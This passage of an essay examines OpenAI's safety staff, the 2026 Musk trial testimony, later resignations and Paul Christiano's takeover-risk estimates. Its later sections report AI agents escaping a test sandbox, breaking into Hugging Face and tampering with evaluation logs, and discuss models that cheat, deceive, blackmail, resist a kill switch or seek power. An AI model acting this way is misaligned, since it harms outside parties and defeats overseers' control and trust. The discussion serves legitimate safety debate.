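The comparison with Anthropic is fair in that a public benefit corporation is not necessarily reckless, but it doesn't address the signatories' complaint. They had joined OpenAI because a nonprofit was in charge, and the nonprofit could continue to exist without keeping control. On a web page about the lawsuit, OpenAI attributes Musk's campaign to jealousy and a wish to derail a competitor. Even if this is true, it has no bearing on what the twelve signatories said in support of his case about how the company recruited them.

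Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" in the motions she had to decide. An amicus brief normally offers a legal perspective, while people who want a court to consider facts usually have to testify so that the other side can question them. Her refusal therefore doesn't mean she disbelieved the former employees. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group that also opposed the restructuring.

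Less than two weeks after the brief, Fortune reported on Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which made a similar case. Some of the same former employees signed it, as did Lessig, Hinton and Russell, and the organisers shared it with OpenAI's nonprofit board. The signatories quoted Brockman, who had once said that the company's true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, not to build AGI itself.

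In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It had been talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court. The announcement gave the former employees much of what they wanted, at least formally. But the attorneys general had far more power than the former employees and may well have reached the same position without them.

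### Testimony at the 2026 trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped with the breach. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Witnesses could therefore discuss OpenAI's safety work only where it was relevant to whether the company had kept to its mission.

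Rosie Campbell, testifying for Musk's side, said she had left OpenAI at the end of 2024 after it disbanded two safety teams. According to Courthouse News, she also criticised OpenAI for launching certain test versions of ChatGPT in India, through its partnership with Microsoft, without first getting approval from its safety process or its board. She thought this showed that the company did not follow its own procedures.

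Her example is more useful than the general complaints of 2024 because it concerns a specific launch and a specific step that OpenAI skipped. It is also relevant to the legitimacy argument, because the public gets less protection than it expects if a company says it reviews its models for safety before release but can launch them first and review them later. But one launch doesn't show how often this happened, and a skipped review doesn't prove that the model did any harm.

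Ilya Sutskever confirmed in testimony on 11 May that he had written a memo about Altman to OpenAI's board in 2023, before the board dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, said in video testimony that the process had started when Sutskever confided his concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Altman told the court on 12 May that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

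Sutskever was co-leading Superalignment when the board dismissed Altman, but he said almost nothing about that team's research in his testimony. The testimony is relevant because the nonprofit could enforce the Charter mainly through the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. When Altman returned, most of the twelve signatories still worked at OpenAI or had only recently left, and they could see that the control they had relied on was weaker than it had looked.

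### Joshua Achiam's testimony

Joshua Achiam viewed OpenAI more favourably than any of these witnesses did. He appeared for the other side on the last day of testimony about liability. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and later led its Mission Alignment team, which Altman announced in September 2024. By the time of the trial he was chief futurist, working on how to deploy advanced AI safely and protect the world from it.

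Achiam told the jury about a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving OpenAI's board. Musk said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind and wanted to go faster on his own. Several safety researchers asked what would happen if Musk started a race to build AGI. Achiam told him it would be unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Piedmont Exedra reports that colleagues later gave Achiam a small trophy with a golden jackass, inscribed with a message never to stop being one "for safety". The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) names two of those colleagues as Dario Amodei and David Luan. OpenAI's lawyer offered the trophy as evidence, but the judge didn't want it.

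The story shows that OpenAI's safety staff could challenge someone as powerful as Musk in front of 50 or 60 people, and that colleagues admired them for it. That is a sign of a healthy culture in 2018. But Musk was leaving, and Achiam was defending OpenAI against a possible competitor. The story would be stronger evidence of the staff's influence if Achiam had challenged a release that Altman wanted and OpenAI had delayed it.

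Achiam also testified that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety and that Altman and Brockman worked unbelievably hard. He gave the jury no example of a product that safety staff had stopped or changed. When Musk's lawyer questioned him, he agreed that his equity in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. That gave him a strong financial interest in OpenAI's success. It doesn't make his testimony false, but his evidence of the company's commitment to safety was mostly his own opinion.

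### The verdict

Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported on 19 May, a day after deliberations were due to begin, that the jury had sided with OpenAI. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers had said she would very likely follow its decision.

The verdict was not a judgment on OpenAI's safety work, because the jurors could reject Musk's claims without deciding whether Campbell or Achiam had described the company more accurately. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told them that in 2017 Musk himself had wanted to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company under his control, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Jurors could find that persuasive and still believe that OpenAI skipped safety reviews.

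### Zoë Hitzig and Achiam leave

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, had resigned three months before the trial. By her own description, she had spent two years at OpenAI as a researcher, helping shape how the company built and priced its models and guiding early safety policies. Her job was partly about safety but not alignment research.

She explained her decision in a New York Times essay in February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote that she had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create, but that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. She worried that earning money from advertisements would tempt the company to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, though she didn't object to all advertising.

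Many safety-minded people join an AI company with the hope that Hitzig described. The company benefits from that hope as soon as they accept the job, but they can find out only later whether anyone will use their advice. Although Hitzig wrote about her disappointment with OpenAI, not about any credibility she had lent it, her two years there fit the argument quite well.

Achiam also left, ifanr reported on 8 July 2026, less than two months after he had defended OpenAI in court. His departure doesn't contradict his testimony, since someone can admire a company and still want to do something else. But OpenAI lost one of the few people with a long record in safety who had recently vouched for it in public.

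### The constraints that insiders won

Safety staff may have made OpenAI more careful than it would otherwise have been, even if they also made it look more careful than it was. Former employees have named several specific results, including the promise about High and Critical models that Saunders helped secure, the external red teaming and early system cards that Brundage credits to his teams, and the ban on erotica and the tests for dangerous abilities that Adler worked on.

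These are much better evidence of restraint than Achiam's general praise. An outsider could have demanded any of them, but someone inside had to run the tests and argue over the wording of the policies.

Some of OpenAI's policies did not last, such as the ban on erotica. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and journalists reported that it had greatly shortened its safety testing. Ngo doubted that many such policies had done much for safety.

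OpenAI became less careful in several respects after many of its safety staff left. One would expect this if the staff had been restraining the company, but also if management had never been committed to its safety policies and dropped them once few people were left to object. Both can be true, in which case the staff did real good that depended on their staying. Competition also grew over the same period, so the departures may not explain much of the change.

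The balance also differs from person to person. Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 45 people working on alignment and policy in 2022. If they had all contributed equally to its credibility, each would have accounted for about 2 per cent of that contribution. An unknown engineer who built a useful test probably gave OpenAI very little credibility and may have prevented some harm. A famous scientist whose team never got its promised computing power could easily have given the company a lot of credibility while preventing little harm.

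Staff can also undo some of the credibility they gave OpenAI by criticising it after they leave. Journalists and senators listened to Saunders, Kokotajlo and Adler largely because they had worked there, and the company's reputation for safety was much worse after they spoke. Until May 2024, however, the exit contracts made such criticism very difficult. OpenAI could benefit from a researcher's reputation when she joined and threaten her equity if she criticised the company after she left. The legitimacy argument is therefore strongest for the years those contracts were in force, roughly 2019 to 2024. Someone who joins now can at least leave and say why, as Hitzig did within days.

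## July to November 2026: new resignations and Christiano's return

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own. According to Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the agents escaped from a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to do well on the test. Former staff cite the incident because nobody had told the agents to do this, and because it looked like reward hacking on a scale that could hurt outsiders.

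One can take the incident seriously without expecting AI to kill everyone. Mounk's guest, the entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan, thinks human extinction through AI is about as pressing a worry as an alien invasion, and mostly blames science fiction for the fear. A writer at Talking Points Memo, a news site, objects to saying that the agents "went rogue", which he compares to saying that paint went rogue because it didn't dry after somebody used the wrong kind. He thinks companies don't really know what they have trained their systems to do, so he expects surprises. But he also finds the companies reckless and wants society to have some control over them, which is close to what David Robinson said when he left OpenAI.

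### David Robinson's essay

Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in the Atlantic on 3 October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. After three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to his essay as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

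He hadn't joined out of fear of AI. Talking Points Memo reports, from his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, that in 2023 he doubted both the grand hopes for AI and the predictions of doom. He now can't be sure that the people who warn of catastrophe are wrong. That makes him a more useful witness than someone who always expected disaster, although the writer adds that anyone who works somewhere for three years is likely to absorb some of its assumptions.

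Robinson mainly criticises iterative deployment. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived on this kind of trial and error, but that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said the approach had worked well for chatbots, but he thought agents, which act in the world, required much more rigour than OpenAI had needed even a few months earlier.

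This charge is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Robinson could believe that OpenAI handled most of his 12 launches acceptably and still think the same habits have become dangerous. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, engineers can often fix the problem before it does much harm. Robinson asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He also worries about attacks on power, water and the systems that control nuclear weapons. Loss of control worries him most, though he thinks it is probably "still a little ways out".

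Altman and Brockman had argued in 2024 that nobody can foresee every problem. Robinson can accept this, because he argues that the consequences of failing to foresee a problem have become much worse.

The Hugging Face incident only partly supports him, because the agents broke in during a test and a later release date would not have prevented it. It is better evidence for his broader complaint that OpenAI learns how weak a safeguard is when it fails. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that he also cited a more recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

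### The comparison with airports and nuclear plants

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like commercial airports and nuclear power stations, where a single mistake doesn't open "a door to disaster". His example is an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The airline has other safeguards, so passengers' safety doesn't depend on that mechanic alone.

If two barriers each fail to hold an agent once in 100 tests, both will fail together only once in 10,000 tests, provided that the failures are independent. They may not be, because an agent pursuing a high score, unlike a tired mechanic, may be trying to get past the next check. If one test in 500 involves an agent skilled enough to defeat both barriers, they will fail together at least once in 500 tests. A third barrier of the same kind might not help much.

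Robinson acknowledged this difficulty in his radio interview. He said companies keep AI in a sandbox, a closed environment, while training it in skills that include breaking out of sandboxes. If AI becomes better at getting out than people are at keeping it in, he said, "we need it to want to do the right thing". Making AI want this is the alignment problem, and he thinks researchers' understanding of it is falling behind the models' abilities. Redundancy would therefore protect people better against today's agents than against the future ones he fears most.

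The comparison is also weak because aviation and nuclear power learned by trial and error too. Tom's Hardware points out that their safety rules came from disasters that killed thousands of people. But AI companies can learn from those disasters without repeating them. Robinson also argues that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. An industry can learn from a meltdown because most people survive it.

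Robinson wants new laws but doesn't think they would be enough. In the radio interview he said government could make this kind of redundancy an expectation, and Talking Points Memo summarises his argument to Klein as a case for regulating AI much like aviation or nuclear power. He put the culture first, presumably because a law can require a second check but can't easily make somebody rushing towards a launch take it seriously. He complained that Silicon Valley lacks "wisdom about what it means to care for people" and that its successful people are too confident to be humble.

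In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models "don’t become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". The spokesperson added that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

As evidence for this, The News International reports that in the weeks before the essay, OpenAI had cancelled its latest model after tests revealed safety problems and had stopped training its most advanced models. Cancelling the model before release kept its faults from harming the public. But OpenAI had also warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, which it probably would not have done if it had kept them under control. The company's reply shows that it can stop, but Robinson had complained that it had too few safeguards before it needed to stop.

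### Robinson's 12 safety reports

Robinson's judgment of his own work is less clear. The passages the press quoted from the essay describe how OpenAI behaves and don't address whether his reports did any good. Talking Points Memo, in its account of the Klein interview, explains that his team told outsiders what a model does and what its risks might be, but doesn't record whether he thought this had made anyone safer. When the radio host asked what he had hoped AI would achieve, he talked about tools that would help people get work done and manage their calendars, and perhaps "help us to be more human".

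His argument does have consequences for safety reports, which disclose what a company knows about a model at launch. If the company discovers many of the model's faults by trial and error afterwards, even an honest report will leave them out. A report published at launch also comes too late to prevent an accident during testing.

The reports may still have been worth writing, because outsiders would have had even less information without them. They may also have made OpenAI look more careful than Robinson now says it was. He is in a good position to judge which effect was larger, since he knows what went into the reports and what managers did with the findings.

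Some readers cared more about his money. ifanr quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Disclosure would help readers judge his motives, but not whether OpenAI has enough safeguards. Another reader thought the essay was the best of its kind because it treated safety as a practical subject with a large literature and established practices in other industries.

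### Christiano joins the board

A few weeks earlier, on 9 September, Christiano (2026) explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* why he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. He was no more reassuring than Robinson, and didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he joined because he believed that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk".

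He also wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His presence on the board may still reassure people despite this disclaimer, but his new position also drew attention to his warnings. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish article, opens with a board member telling an audience that an AI accident will probably kill many of them, and gives his position and his work on RLHF as reasons to listen.

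Christiano thought the danger had become urgent partly because AI may soon be able to do AI research without people. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, while Christiano guessed it would take between several months and several years. The automated researchers would improve the systems that do the research, including themselves. He wrote that if this feedback is strong enough, six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the transformer appeared nearly a decade ago. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

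Christiano was also worried that companies use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. This could give an agent a reason to seek power and resources, undermine human control and cover its tracks, since each of these can help it get more reward. He wrote that recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility".

In a footnote, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. Those figures imply a risk of about 11.5 per cent over the second and third years if the first passes safely. He stressed that the numbers expressed his own beliefs and didn't come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

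### From 15 per cent to a coin flip

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports his statement that an AI takeover could be like a coin flip alongside the 15 per cent he had given in September. Readers could easily conclude that he had more than tripled his estimate in two months.

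But the figures are based on different assumptions. Christiano and Wiblin make clear that the coin flip applies if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. The 15 per cent was Christiano's overall estimate, allowing for whatever precautions people will take. In the lecture he said he hoped the real probability was much lower than a coin flip, though he thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies.

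His one-year estimates are easier to compare. In mid-November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Although that sounds well above his earlier estimate of 4 per cent, he may have raised it only slightly, or not at all, because 4 is closer to 10 than to 1 in ratio terms (10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1).

He had reasons to raise it. thezvi quotes him as saying that two developments in the previous two months had greatly changed his view of how fast AI could advance. One was how well AI systems did in mathematics and computer science research. The other was data from Anthropic and METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, which were consistent with AI progress roughly doubling in speed within a year.

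He told Patel that the risk would be significantly higher than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. This agrees fairly well with his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If people lost control in half of those cases, the risk would be about 17 per cent.

Hinton, who had followed the lectures, said he found the message terrifying and planned to repeat it to a group of government leaders. In December 2024 he had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years, whereas Christiano was talking about months.

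### The 2023 verdict after the Hugging Face incident

None of this is a new verdict on Christiano's RLHF research. His September statement doesn't mention RLHF. Neither the published summary of the Hinton Lectures nor the list of topics for his November interview with Patel addresses whether the research was worthwhile. Patel had given the invention of RLHF its own chapter in their 2023 conversation.

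In October, Christiano told journalists that RLHF was "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", BetaKit reported. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, so this isn't an admission of error.

Christiano was right that people would be able to study reward hacking before it became catastrophic. In the lectures he described models that increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get high scores. Researchers also produce misbehaviour on purpose in what they call model organisms, after the fruit flies that biologists study. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that experiments designed to elicit bad behaviour have found blackmail and deception as well as cheating. Christiano had wanted safety researchers to learn from real failures instead of arguing about imaginary ones, and they now have many real failures to study.

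The failures also support Christiano's critics, who had warned that RLHF would remove only the misbehaviour that human raters can see. According to his lectures, when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. In 2023 he had answered the critics by suggesting that researchers check a weak judge's ratings against those of a stronger one. Researchers can still do this, but it offers little protection if the AI has altered the records the stronger judge examines. Spider's Web reports that during the Hugging Face incident the agents interfered with logs and ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation.

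However, reward hacking by agents isn't necessarily a failure of RLHF. A program can often check whether an agent has completed a task, such as finding a flaw in software, so the reward needn't depend on human approval. A person who watched the agents break into another company would surely have marked them down. To that extent, the incident supports one of the old arguments for RLHF, that AI should learn from human judgment and not just from scores a program calculates. But people can only judge what an AI is doing if they can follow it, and Christiano expects that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow.

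Christiano's hopes for the methods meant to follow RLHF have been partly borne out. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing it than he had hoped. In 2023 Christiano thought such methods might align systems somewhat more capable than humans. According to Patel, Christiano now expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. His own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative, and he put its chance of success closer to 10 per cent than to 50.

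Christiano's expectation that a dramatic warning would make companies slow down is harder to judge. In 2022 he had imagined an experiment in which a model behaves perfectly and then suddenly disables its overseer. The Hugging Face incident was an accident, and the agents didn't first behave well for a long time. But Christiano considers it close to the real danger. He said it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't come to see humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely. The warning had some effect, since OpenAI stopped some of its training in the following months, but in November he was still arguing that the companies should slow down.

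Christiano clearly misjudged how quickly AI would advance, as he says himself. This matters for the 2023 defence because he expected researchers to do much of their best safety work once they had nearly dangerous systems to study. If AI starts to improve itself as fast as he now fears, that period may last only months. Work done in advance would then be more valuable, because nobody would have time to develop it later, but researchers would also have less time to improve on it.

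His remaining hope, as Patel describes it, is that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence while they rapidly improve. People would have to trust the work of systems that had themselves learned to pursue high scores.

### Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike

Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models and wanted to work on debate next, is among the most pessimistic of the former staff. According to The News International, he wrote in Time that there is around a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI will drive humanity extinct. He was chief scientist of the UK's AI Safety Institute and now, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, has the same job at an organisation called Resolution.

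Irving's number resembles Christiano's coin flip, but the outcome he predicted is considerably worse. Christiano was estimating the chance of a takeover, which some people might survive, and only if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way. Irving was estimating the chance that everyone dies. Nobody can test such a prediction in advance, and it isn't a judgment of his research, because he could believe that debate is a good method and still expect companies to use it too late or not at all.

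Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over its priorities, was much more hopeful in early 2026, when he led Anthropic's Alignment Science team. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models", he told Transformer. Companies had improved their models in fairly small steps, so researchers could see what went wrong with one and do better with the next.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, drew a stronger conclusion. He quit his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. Leike didn't go that far. He said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet, and that people have to keep working on a problem even if they know it can be solved.

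Leike was arguing for trial and error, which Robinson blamed for OpenAI's failures. Their views are partly compatible, since Leike was describing how researchers improve alignment and Robinson was objecting to failures that endanger the public. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so companies can't assume that mistakes made in research will stay there.

Leike and Christiano disagree more importantly about the size of the steps. If six months bring more progress than the past decade, researchers will have few chances to learn from one model before a far more powerful one replaces it. Christiano gave a reason to expect this in his second lecture. He estimated that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, BetaKit (2026) reported, and asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine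 learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power. These differences are also the best reason to think that Leike's approach will have time to work.

Leike made his case months before the Hugging Face incident and the advances in mathematics, so it would be unfair to treat it as his answer to either.

### Whether to stay

In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published an opinion piece asking employees of the leading AI companies to leave if they put safety first. Robinson had already left, but according to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, though the pace of work made this next to impossible. Someone who goes straight from one launch report to the next has little time to ask whether the company should launch models this way.

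Unlike Robinson, Christiano sits on the foundation's board and doesn't work for the company, so he can ask for evidence without having to help meet a launch date. Robinson's reason for leaving therefore doesn't count against Christiano's decision to join. Whether he was right to join will depend on whether OpenAI changes its plans when his committee objects. Outsiders can't tell yet, and he didn't discuss particular companies' decisions when he spoke to journalists in October.

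People who stay aren't necessarily less worried than those who leave. Christiano wrote that many researchers and leaders at OpenAI and other companies had expressed concern that AI can't be developed safely if it rapidly improves itself. He agreed with a recent post on the subject by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. An employee who shares this concern could stay because OpenAI is in a position to reduce the danger and needs people who want it to, which is much the same reason Christiano joined. But that employee also lends the company some credibility, and most employees can't publish a disclaimer as freely as a board member can.

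Researchers may also have become more careful about what they share. The Wall Street Journal reported on 2 October that three alignment and safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had parted ways with them for violating its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which reported on Robinson's resignation, didn't report any connection between it and these departures.

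Joshua Achiam, who had testified to OpenAI's commitment to safety in May and left in July, didn't think the company had explained enough. ifanr quotes him as saying that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal. OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner on a similar charge in 2024, though he maintained that he had only asked outside researchers to comment on a safety document. Unless OpenAI is more specific, the researchers who remain can't tell whether asking for such comments could get them fired.
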